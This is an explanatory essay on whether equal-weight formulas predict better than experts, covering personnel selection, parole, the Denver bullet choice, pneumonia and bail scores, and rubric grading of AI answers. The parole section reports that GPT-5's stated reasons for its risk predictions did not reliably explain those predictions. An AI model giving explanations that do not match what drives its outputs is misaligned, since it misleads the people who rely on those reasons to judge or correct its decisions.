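*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) extended Dawes's experiment with random weights to 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates using interviews, group discussions, tests and other exercises. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

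The formulas used the psychologists' own seven ratings, so the psychologists and the formulas differed mainly in how they combined them. Yu and Kuncel drew positive random weights in two ways. In one, they applied a single set of seven weights to every candidate. In the other, they drew a new set for each candidate, to imitate a judge whose standards change all the time. They did each 10,000 times. The table gives the validities, using averages for the random weights:

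| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Same random weights for all candidates | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Unit weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best possible weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Random weights kept the same for all candidates did better than the psychologists in 77 per cent of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. The psychologists at Company B did little better than weights picked anew at random for each candidate. They had evidently noticed useful things about the candidates, since a plain sum of their ratings predicted much better than their overall verdicts.

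Some of the figures for Company B don't fit together. In the earlier sample, unit weights beat two-thirds of the sets of random weights, yet their reported validity is below the random average. The psychologists beat more than 90 per cent of the draws with changing weights, but their reported validity only equals the average of those draws. Validities of about .35 for unit weights and .20 for the psychologists would fit the percentages better, and the psychologists would still be well behind.

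Yu and Kuncel tested the best possible weights on the same candidates they had used to fit them, which inflates the weights' validities. The correction that Kuncel and colleagues used in 2013 lowers these validities to about .14, .33 and .25 for new candidates, so regression would have had no clear advantage over unit weights, even with 28 to 60 candidates per cue.

The inconsistency may come from differences between psychologists as well as from each psychologist's own inconsistency. Each column pools the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, and there were too few candidates per psychologist to measure each one's accuracy separately. If two psychologists each apply steady but different standards, their pooled ratings will look inconsistent. Averaging several psychologists' ratings of each candidate would reduce both kinds of inconsistency, and Yu and Kuncel recommend it for organisations that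 want to keep human judgment.

### Objections to formulas

Dawes ended his 1979 paper by answering objections he had heard repeatedly from readers and audiences. Some of his answers are stronger than others.

The psychologist Robert Holt suggested in 1970 that clinicians mainly try to understand people, and that prediction may not be a very important part of their work. Dawes replied that understanding someone should bring at least some ability to predict what they will do. His reply is fair when a clinician makes forecasts, such as whether a patient will relapse. But a therapist also needs to know what would happen if the treatment changed, and a correlation between test scores and later outcomes doesn't measure that knowledge.

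Dawes's answer to Remus and Jenicke on the costs of different mistakes is weaker. He replied that they had named no cost function favouring the clinicians, but such functions are easy to construct. Suppose a clinician and a formula each classify 100 people who are psychotic and 100 who aren't. The clinician recognises only 50 of the psychotic patients but never calls anyone else psychotic. The formula gets 80 right in each group. The formula's classifications correlate better with the truth (.60 compared with .58), and it makes 40 mistakes to the clinician's 50. But if wrongly calling someone psychotic does five times as much harm as missing a case, the formula's mistakes do 120 units of harm and the clinician's do 50. If missing a case is instead five times as harmful, the formula's mistakes still do 120 units of harm, but the clinician's do 250.

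Dawes could reasonably ask for evidence that real clinicians make their mistakes in such a favourable pattern. But the lack of an example doesn't show that the harm done by different mistakes is unimportant, and Dawes was the one recommending a change in practice. A better reply would have been that a clinic can adjust a formula's cut-off to account for that harm. In medicine, the few studies comparing diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment have rarely found the rules better. The differences seem to come largely from how much evidence each requires before ruling out a disease, so the better choice depends on the harm done by missed cases and by false alarms.

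Some critics said that the studies had tested the wrong experts. Dawes asked who the right ones were and why they should do better, and pointed out that nobody had produced them in 25 years. The burden of proof is reasonably on the critics, because anyone who knows of better judges can test them. Later evidence also supports Dawes. Many of the experts in Kuncel and colleagues' samples knew the job and the organisation well, yet the formula had the higher uncorrected correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. But Kim and McLeod's best bankruptcy expert predicted better than every model of the experts, so Dawes's reply doesn't hold for every individual or field.

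Grades and diagnoses are fairly short-term outcomes, and experts might be better at predicting a whole career. Dawes answered that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. Experts would overtake formulas only if the formulas lost accuracy faster, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that. The results on advancement give the objection a little support, because the formulas' lead was smaller there than for job performance and disappeared in the estimate for new cases. Perhaps assessors have a good idea of the kind of person their organisation promotes. Neither Dawes's argument nor these results settle the question. There are only five samples on advancement, and in the one with unit weights the formula was well ahead, at .37 to .23.

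A dean objected that "Twice nothing is nothing," because the formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only .4 and the admissions committee's was .2. Dawes replied that accounting for 16 per cent of the variation is better than accounting for 4 per cent. He also thought the dean was assuming that some other method could predict the remaining 84 per cent, although much of a career depends on chance. A student may join a research group that falls apart, develop an addiction or find a happy relationship.

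This reply holds, but comparing 16 per cent with 4 per cent exaggerates the practical benefit. If a department admits the top fifth of its applicants, the students it admits would average .56 standard deviations above the average applicant with a validity of .4, and .28 above with a validity of .2. Doubling the correlation therefore doubles the benefit rather than quadrupling it, which is still a large gain from a method that takes less work.

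Dawes also tried to explain why people trust experts so much. They remember striking successes, especially cases in which someone defied a formula. Predictions can also make themselves come true, as when a waiter who expects a small tip gives poor service and then gets one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how strong this confidence can be. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. Such examples explain how people could trust experts too much, but they don't show that a particular expert is wrong. Dawes suggested that clinicians keep records of their predictions, which could show whether they are.

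Dawes's ethical argument begins with a young woman he overheard complaining that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of "mere numbers", without an interview. She asked how the department could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped, because grades summarise three and a half years of work while an interview lasts half an hour. He considered it unethical to claim, without evidence, that people's judgments of an applicant are better than predictions based on the numbers. Making an exception for one applicant with a low score also means rejecting another with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

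The point about exceptions is good, because the person who loses a place is easy to overlook. But accuracy is only part of fairness. An applicant may want to correct a mistake in the record, explain a bad year or hear the reasons for a decision, and a more accurate ranking doesn't give them a chance to do any of these. Dawes also said little about unfairness in the measurements themselves, remarking only that surely not all of an applicant's professors were biased against them. Yu and Kuncel cite surveys in which people described mechanical methods as impersonal, unfair and even unethical, and worry that organisations will reject a useful formula altogether if they can't combine it with human judgment.

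### The broken leg

Experts can notice facts that a formula leaves out. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* retells Meehl's famous example, in which a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the movies. A clinician who knows that the man has just broken his leg has good reason to disregard the formula.

Someone counting evidence would treat the broken leg as one item against many, but its likelihood ratio is extreme. If a newly broken leg is 200 times rarer among people who go to the movies than among people who stay at home, the odds that the person will go fall from 9 to 0.045, a probability of about 4 per cent. Equal weights can't represent such a fact, and neither can regression if the fact was too rare to appear in the data, but a separate rule that overrides the total can.

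Allowing experts to override a formula helps only if they can tell a broken leg from an ordinary complication. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. It gets two wrong because it leaves out a decisive fact, and it gets 70 per cent of the rest right. An expert who reverses only those two predictions gains two correct answers. If the expert also reverses ten ordinary predictions, seven correct answers become wrong and three wrong ones become right. That loses four correct answers, so the expert ends up with two fewer than the formula alone. At 70 per cent accuracy, the expert breaks even by reversing five ordinary predictions for every two good overrides.

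Yu and Kuncel give two reasons to expect experts to override formulas too often. Decisive facts are rare by definition, so there are few chances to benefit from them. People also see exceptions where there are none, partly because a warning sign makes a compelling story. The experts in the selection studies could consider unusual facts in their overall ratings, but any benefit was too small to make up for their inconsistency.

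Stronger evidence on overrides comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They report that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The managers were not assigned at random, so differences between workplaces could explain part of this, but the result is what we would expect if most overrides were mistakes.

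Dawes saw a more drastic override at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where staff stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. Any formula for this task will make many errors, and some will look foolish to a clinician who knows the patient. These errors justify abandoning the formula only if the clinicians make fewer or less harmful ones, and Meehl's clinicians had all predicted less well than the formula.

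Kuncel and colleagues propose two compromises. An organisation can use a formula to screen out most applicants and let experts choose among the rest. Or experts can start from the formula's score, make only limited changes and write down their reasons. Someone can later check whether the changes improved the predictions. If the same reason keeps proving correct, the organisation can add it to the formula as another cue.

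### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often works well. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen or what to do, and the person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

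Fire commanders meet these conditions fairly well. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two possible plans, but found that they usually considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If the plan seemed likely to fail, the commander changed it or considered another. Chess masters also rely on recognition. By one estimate, they know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

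An environment can be uncertain and still meet the first condition. Poker players often lose hands they played well, but good play reliably improves their chances. Graduate admissions meet neither condition well. The cues are weak, a committee waits years to learn how its students turn out, and it never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Clinicians who diagnose patients from test profiles may never learn whether they were right.

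Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why the experts in Dawes's studies did badly. They also suggest that he chose tasks on which people were likely to fail. In the ellipse experiment, which met both conditions, people predicted far better, though still not as well as unit weights. Intuition is useful when the conditions are met, but it can still do worse than a formula.

Klein's field studies can't settle that question either, because most of them didn't compare experts with formulas. Researchers in his tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of success, while researchers in Meehl's tradition measure the accuracy of experts' predictions. A fire commander who is much better than other commanders might still do no better than a formula would, if someone wrote one.

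Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses.

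The nurses had learned which cues to look for and what each one meant, which is the kind of expertise Dawes thought experts had. Now that the cues are on a list, a hospital could score each one and add up the scores. It would have to test whether the sum did better than the nurses, but it couldn't have built the sum without their knowledge.

### Reading parole hearings

In most of the comparisons in the meta-analyses, a formula used the same coded facts as the expert, or fewer. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout defend what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, which is that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts who have the same evidence. Until recently, a formula could use an interview only after someone had turned it into numbers, but language models can read the transcript directly.

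Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, asked seven language models to read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and assess each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a machine learning model trained on 91 administrative variables from each of 4,000 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted better than the trained model, although it had no training on arrest outcomes for this task.

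GPT-5 had different evidence from the trained model and also combined it differently, so the result doesn't show which difference gave it the advantage. A hearing may reveal how someone talks about the crime, or whether they have a realistic plan for work and housing, and administrative records may contain neither. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables, or by adding facts coded from the transcripts to the trained model. The comparison also doesn't directly test equal weights, because the trained model learned from past outcomes.

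The sample is also small. If about 30 of the 113 people were rearrested, and a model ranks someone who was rearrested above someone who wasn't about 70 per cent of the time, that percentage has a standard error of about six points. The best of seven models on one small sample also tends to do worse on the next. The result is promising evidence that transcripts contain useful information, but it is too early to rely on the size of GPT-5's lead.

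A study of defendants in a randomised trial suggests that the extra information matters. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model predicted reoffending from standard coded facts, but its predictions added nothing useful to a statistical model that already used those facts. This is only indirect evidence that GPT-5's advantage in the parole study came from the transcripts, because the defendants and the method were different. In medicine, AMIA's medical informatics seminar *Large Language Models Are Less Effective at Clinical Prediction Tasks* (2025) reports that language models predicted less well than machine learning models trained on local data.

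Dawes and colleagues discussed an older study of parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' predictions were almost unrelated to what prisoners did after release, but a few facts from the record predicted it modestly. If GPT-5's result holds up in larger samples, interviews may contain useful evidence that human interviewers fail to use well, much as the biopsy ratings contained evidence that the pathologists used poorly.

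GPT-5 can also give reasons for each prediction in plain language, which an ordinary machine learning model can't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, suggests that opacity may be one reason machine learning is rarely used to assess the risk of crime. But Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons didn't reliably explain its predictions. If a prisoner dealt with the problem given as the reason, the predicted risk might stay the same. Similarly, human experts often don't know how they weigh information.

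Anyone can see exactly how each fact affected the total in an equally weighted sum. Researchers could measure how much accuracy a parole board would give up for this transparency by coding the transcripts into a dozen cues, adding them up with equal weights, and comparing the totals with GPT-5's predictions for the same people.

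## Equal weights in use: public choices, risk scores and the grading of AI outputs

People can use equal weights even for decisions that can't be checked against an outcome. A parole board can eventually compare its predictions with rearrest records, but many public decisions have no such record. Dawes's main example is a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, which the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped settle and described in 1976.

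### The Denver bullet

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition because the standard round-nosed bullet too often left a person able to fire back. The police chief wanted a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact, and argued that it would stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

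Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do and left ballistics experts to judge what each bullet does. The policymakers' answers came down to three dimensions: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso can't return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. The experts then rated the bullets on each dimension without having to decide how much an officer's safety was worth, and council members no longer needed an opinion on ballistics.

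In the ratings, stopping effectiveness depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while the risks to the person shot and to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three dimensions, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. That led them to a bullet with more stopping effectiveness and less risk of injury or harm to bystanders than the standard one. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the department had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

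Dawes thought the case showed once more that people need to choose the right variables and then simply add them up. But unlike his other examples, it had no criterion against which to check the weights. The experts' ratings were predictions, which records of later shootings could in principle have proved wrong. The weights expressed what people in Denver cared about, so no record could show that stopping effectiveness deserved a third of the weight. Equal weights settled a disagreement about values, and their success in Denver is not evidence of how well they predict.

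The weights may also have mattered less than it seems. The new bullet was rated better than the old one on all three dimensions, so anyone who accepted the ratings should have preferred it whatever their weights. The weights mattered only for choosing between the new bullet and the other candidates.

The weights were not neutral either. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave the risk of harm about two-thirds of the total weight. It would have had half if the policymakers had listed harm as one dimension. Whoever writes the list can give their own concern more weight by splitting it into several headings.

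### Choosing among the best options

McClelland objected in 1978 that the usual argument for equal weights doesn't apply when someone has to choose a single option. No sensible person would choose a *dominated* option, one for which some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so dominated options can be discarded. With two attributes, if one remaining option is better than another on the first attribute, it must be worse on the second, since otherwise it would dominate the other option. The attributes are therefore negatively correlated among the remaining options, even if they are positively correlated in the full list. Equal weights do worst when attributes are negatively correlated.

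For example, test scores and grades usually rise together. A committee can easily choose an applicant with a GRE score of 700 and a GPA of 3.8 over one with 400 and 2.5. The choice is hard when one applicant has high scores and low grades and the other has the reverse.

Dawes noted in a footnote that only eight of the Denver bullets were undominated, so any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight. But the eight included both the safest bullet and the one with the most stopping power, and people were arguing about the choice between those two.

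McClelland reexamined the ratings of 80 bullets for stopping effectiveness and for the risk that someone shot in the torso would die within two weeks. Only three could rank first, whatever positive weights were used. In the table, each attribute runs from 0 for the worst of the three to 1 for the best. The last three columns give the weighted total when stopping effectiveness gets .2, .5 or .7 of the weight.

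| Bullet | Stopping | Safety | Total at .2 | Total at .5 | Total at .7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | .80 | .50 | .30 |
| B | .28 | .86 | .74 | .57 | .45 |
| C | 1 | 0 | .20 | .50 | .70 |

Bullet A scores highest if stopping effectiveness gets less than a third of the weight, B if it gets between .33 and .54, and C if it gets more. Equal weights select B. Choosing B loses more than a third of the possible value for someone who gives stopping effectiveness .7 of the weight, but only 7 per cent for someone who gives it .2.

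An undominated bullet may still not have the highest total under any weighting. For example, none of the three dominates a hypothetical bullet that scores .60 for stopping effectiveness and .40 for safety. But its total is higher than B's only if the weight on stopping effectiveness is more than .59, and higher than C's only if that weight is less than .50, so it can't beat both. This is why a weighted sum could choose only three of the eight.

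The table also shows how much the Denver choice could have depended on which dimensions were counted. If harm to bystanders exactly follows the risk of death, weighting the three dimensions equally gives stopping effectiveness a third of the weight, and A and B tie at .67 on these scales.

The result of equal weighting also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone withdraws bullet C, which wasn't going to win, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 again. A now scores 0 for stopping and 1 for safety, and B scores the reverse, so B's clear win becomes a tie. A group using equal weights should therefore agree on the scales before it sees the results.

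Dawes's defence of correlation as a measure of ranking is less convincing here, because a high correlation across 80 bullets can come mostly from correctly ranking bullets that nobody would choose. McClelland measured the value of the chosen option as a share of the highest value available. By this measure, equal weights lost 13 per cent in Newman's comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, which used weights from the Automobile Club of Southern California. The car that equal weights selected was worth 59 points by the club's weights, compared with 68 for the club's own choice. Rank weights (11 for the most important attribute, 10 for the next and so on) selected the same car as the club.

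That loss is real only for someone who shares the club's priorities, because nobody had tested the club's weights against anything else. Rank weights suit a single buyer, who usually knows what matters most. They would have helped less in Denver, where the parties disagreed about what mattered most.

The objection is weaker in some other situations. A department with 20 places can admit an applicant whom another dominates, so the correlation among all the applicants still matters. If one option is nearly the best on both attributes, using equal weights will usually lead to it or something close to it. McClelland also grants that when the ratings are very unreliable, even a 20 per cent loss may not matter. For a choice between a few well-measured options, though, it is easy to work out which wins under each plausible set of weights. A council could then argue about three bullets knowing what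 it would lose by choosing each, which seems better than applying equal weights without seeing those trade-offs.

Dawes describes another public use of points, at the University of Oregon. In 1970 he suggested that a committee divide cuts in federal fellowships among departments by a point system based on merit and need. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it couldn't defend cuts based on intuition. Here too the points made a decision easier to justify, but there was no later outcome to show whether the cuts were right.

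### Point scores in medicine and bail

Risk scores do have a criterion. CURB-65, a score doctors use for adults with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. W. S. Lim and colleagues, who introduced it in 2003, found that 0.7 per cent of patients with no points died within 30 days, compared with 57 per cent of those with all five. On average, each point therefore multiplied the odds of death by nearly three.

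The main alternative to CURB-65, the Pneumonia Severity Index, combines 20 facts with weights from a regression. Drahomir Aujesky and colleagues compared the two scores in 2005 on 3,181 patients. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the index gave the patient who died the higher risk about 81 per cent of the time, and CURB-65 did so about 76 per cent of the time. The index also uses four times as many facts, so equal weighting accounts for at most part of this gap. CURB-65 isn't a pure test of equal weights, because Lim and colleagues used data on deaths to choose its five items.

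In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home until the trial or must post bail. Many defendants can't afford bail and wait in jail. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, built a point score for this decision from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in one large city. They started with two cues, the defendant's age and the number of court dates the defendant had missed before. They used a regression to predict who would fail to appear, rescaled its weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers:

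| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases everyone with 10 points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and is released, while a 23-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and has to post bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84 per cent of defendants, compared with the 69 per cent released by judges, and would raise the share who fail to appear only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. The score did almost exactly as well as a random forest that used 64 facts about each case. In 22 other data sets, simple rules built in the same way were also often competitive with machine learning.

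The comparison with judges is less certain than the one with the random forest. Nobody knows whether the defendants who had to post bail would have come to court if the judge had released them without bail, so Jung and colleagues had to estimate this from similar defendants. But a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records don't contain. The researchers tested how much this could affect the results and report that their conclusions held up.

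Judges may already rely on only a few cues. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton in which simple decision trees using a few cues accurately reproduced UK bail decisions. If American judges also rely on a few cues, simplicity alone doesn't explain the score's advantage. Consistency probably explains more of it, because some judges in the American data released more than 90 per cent of defendants and others only half. Judges also released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

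The points in the bail score are rounded regression weights, so its success isn't direct evidence for equal ones. But we can use the table to check how much the exact points matter. The age points already rise in equal steps, while the first missed court date adds six points and the fourth adds one. If both columns instead ran from 0 to 4, and a total of four or more meant bail, the decision would be the same in 23 of the 25 combinations of age and record.

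The two exceptions are at opposite corners of the table. The count would require bail from 18-to-20-year-olds who have never missed a court date and from people over 50 who have missed four or more, whereas the fitted score would release both groups. The mistake about the younger group could affect many defendants, so 23 out of 25 may overstate how good the count is. The count also takes its age bands from the regression, and someone without data would have had to guess them.

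As with diagnosis, someone has to choose the cut-off. A higher one keeps more people out of jail but leads to more missed hearings. In the city that Jung and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant won't appear. Where judges may also consider public safety, they have to weigh a second kind of harm, and the problem becomes more like the one in Denver.

### Checklists for AI outputs

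Researchers now often grade language models' answers with a checklist called a *rubric*. Another language model, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. Developers compare answers by these scores and use them as a reward when they train models. Equal weights are the common default, according to *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

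They illustrate the danger with a question about the capital of France. An answer that correctly names Paris can score lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing, because two of the criteria are about style and only one is about correctness. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem when the same recommendation earns points under three checklist items.

Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which of two criteria mattered more for a given question. They did this for every pair of criteria, in both orders, and turned the replies into weights. They then tested the weights on six collections of paired answers with known preferences, keeping the checklists and the verifier's verdicts the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score:

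| Test set | Source of the criteria | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Test set | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | Test set | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | Language model | 76.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Language model | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | Language model | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Language model | 72.0 | 76.2 |

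The paper's headline gain of 5.79 per cent is the relative improvement in the last row, where accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. The average gain across the six rows was 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their method separately for each test set, which probably makes the gains somewhat larger than a new user would get. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign all the weights at once gained only 0.2 points on average, so importance weights help only if the model can judge importance well.

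The weights made more difference in training. A small model's win rate on a standard test, adjusted for the length of its answers, was 16.7 per cent before training. It rose to 19.1 per cent with equal weights in the reward and to 23.5 per cent with importance weights.

By contrast, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that none of three alternatives was consistently better than a simple weighted sum. They kept the verdicts on expert-written criteria fixed and compared four ways of combining them: the simple sum, grouping the criteria into a hierarchy, adjusting the weights statistically, and doing both. With two different verifiers, accuracy always stayed between 71.3 and 73.3 per cent.

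The simple sum already used importance scores from 1 to 5, which a language model had assigned to each criterion, so this result need not contradict Yang and colleagues. Qian and colleagues never tested equal weights, so their result doesn't show how much importance weights improve on equal ones. It suggests that more elaborate methods add little once the weights reflect importance.

The table gives little support to another possible explanation, that good criteria make weights unnecessary. The average gain was about 2.6 points both for the two test sets that came with their own criteria and for the four whose criteria came from a language model. This is only a rough check, because the test sets also differ in their questions.

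Unequal weights can help even when all the criteria are equally important, because some of the verifier's verdicts are more certain than others. The verifier can easily check whether an answer has a heading, but its verdict on whether the tone is kind may be close to a guess. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, put each criterion to the verifier in six wordings and gave less weight to verdicts that changed with the wording. They used about 2,000 verdicts with known correct answers to decide how much to reduce the weights.

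Across five test sets and three verifiers, this method was more accurate than equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points. Part of the gain came from using the majority of six verdicts instead of a single verdict. Majority verdicts with equal weights gained 1.2 points on average, so the weights seem to account for most of the rest. An unreliable verdict is a cue with low validity, and giving it a full point has the same effect as adding a weak test score to a sum.

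The choice of criteria can matter far more than how they are weighted. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-written criteria with ones written by a language model and kept the weights equal, accuracy fell from about 79 per cent to 53, barely better than guessing. On ResearchQA, the drop was only about 5 points. The RubricBench result fits Dawes's view that the most valuable expertise is knowing what to look for.

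In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to choose between answers and, separately, to compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons, excluding two models whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much each attribute should count, as in the Denver dispute. But agreement fell to 66 per cent on whether the final answer was correct and 64 per cent on factual accuracy, so the models also disagreed about important facts.

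Cao and colleagues then fitted weights for the 87 attributes to the preferences recorded in each of 17 data sets. The models' average agreement with those preferences on new cases rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. The lower figure is for the models' own overall choices, so this is another comparison of a judge with a formula, and it doesn't show whether equal weights would have done as well. People or graders tended to prefer longer answers in one data set and shorter ones in another. Whether a checklist should add or subtract a point for length therefore depends on whose preferences the score is meant to match.

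## Counting reasons in ordinary argument

AI answers graded with a checklist are all judged by the same criteria, but someone who lists reasons for and against a claim, such as that a firm will fail or a policy will work, makes a new list for each claim. Dawes didn't test such lists, and they lack several features of his cases.

Dawes used the same cues for every person in a data set. Every applicant to Oregon was assessed on GRE score, grade average and college, so the committee's liking for an applicant could not change the number of cues. In an argument, the number of reasons depends on who looks for them and for how long. Suppose there are five equally good reasons on each side, and someone who hopes the claim is true finds 80 per cent of the reasons for it and 40 per cent of those against. On average, that person will count four reasons for the claim and two against, although the evidence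 is evenly balanced.

Reasons also have no common scale. Standardising a cue requires its average and spread across many cases, and a reason that comes up once has neither. It gets one point only because someone wrote it down as a separate item. It may also be unclear which conclusion a reason supports. A price cut can be a sign that a firm is confident or that it is desperate, whereas everyone agreed that high grades pointed towards success.

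Finally, Dawes could check his sums against known outcomes, including those of 861 patients in one data set. Most claims that people argue about come up only once, and many never get a definite answer. Someone choosing a career can't check a count of reasons this way, but forecasters could, by keeping their lists of reasons for a few hundred questions and comparing the counts with the outcomes.

The flat maximum still applies to any fixed set of items whose directions are known, so moderately wrong weights will rarely reverse a lopsided verdict. The finding that equal weights beat experts doesn't carry over in the same way, because it came from cues that knowledgeable people had selected before anyone looked at the individual case.

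### Franklin's two columns

In a September 1772 letter, reprinted in Sauter's *Decision Support Systems For Business Intelligence*, Benjamin Franklin answered the chemist Joseph Priestley's request for advice about an important decision. Franklin thought such decisions were hard mainly because people never have all the reasons in mind at once. To remedy this, he divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, Pro and Con, and spent three or four days noting reasons as they occurred to him.

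He then estimated the weight of each reason and crossed out opposing reasons that balanced. If one reason for the plan seemed equal to two against it, he crossed out all three. If nothing important occurred to him in the next day or two, he decided for the side that still had reasons left. He called this "moral or prudential algebra".

Suppose a new job has a higher salary and a shorter journey to work, but a worse pension, less holiday and a smaller office. A bare count is 3 to 2 against taking it. If the higher salary matters as much as the pension and holiday together, Franklin's method removes those three items. Only the journey and the office are left, and someone who cares more about the journey should take the job.

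Franklin's method of comparing pros and cons is a weighted sum that needs no numbers, though people often treat such a list as a count. Comparing reasons directly also avoids having to find a common scale. Small errors in the comparisons do little harm unless the final balance is close. But the method has no check for overlap, and a person who jots down reasons over several days can easily write the same one twice in different words.

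### Many weak arguments or one strong one

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, started an online debate about how to judge questions without clear-cut evidence. He had always looked for one relatively strong argument but found that his opinions kept changing as he learned more. People whose opinions held up better seemed to rely on many independent weak arguments.

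His main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. He gave six arguments:

- Graduates in these subjects earn more.
- Finance and software, which pay well, require quantitative skills.
- A quantitative degree signals intelligence to employers.
- Quantitative work gives students more objective feedback, which improves their thinking generally.
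- Conventional wisdom supports the claim.
- Sinick's clever friends, who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, had never attacked this part of it.

Sinick also had an objection to each argument. If the objections were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, all six would succeed only about 1.5 per cent of the time. He allowed for some overlap among the objections and put his confidence in the claim at about 90 per cent.

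The 1.5 per cent is the chance that every argument fails, not the chance that the claim is false. An argument that survives its objection may still be weak. But 90 per cent is reasonable on other assumptions. Six independent arguments that each multiply the odds by 1.5 raise a probability of 50 per cent to 92 per cent. Three such arguments raise it only to 77 per cent, and three may be closer to the real number of independent arguments, because conventional wisdom probably comes from the earnings figures, as Sinick noted, and his friends may have had no other information.

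Several readers replied that weak arguments are too easy to find. Someone who wants a claim to be true can produce half a dozen of them, but wanting it doesn't make a flawed proof rigorous. Suppose a determined supporter would find five plausible arguments 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true, and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. If we initially give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, learning that the supporter has found five arguments raises that to only 54 per cent.

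A similar bias arises without any effort when a person is surrounded by one side's supporters and hears dozens of weak arguments for that side and few for the other. One reader suggested comparing the strongest argument on each side in that situation instead of counting arguments.

Arguments can also share a hidden assumption. Sinick gave an example against his own method, in which an investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues favour it, the plan looks good and the founders are impressive. A bubble could explain all four. He suggested checking whether the same objection would defeat all the arguments, in which case they amount to one argument.

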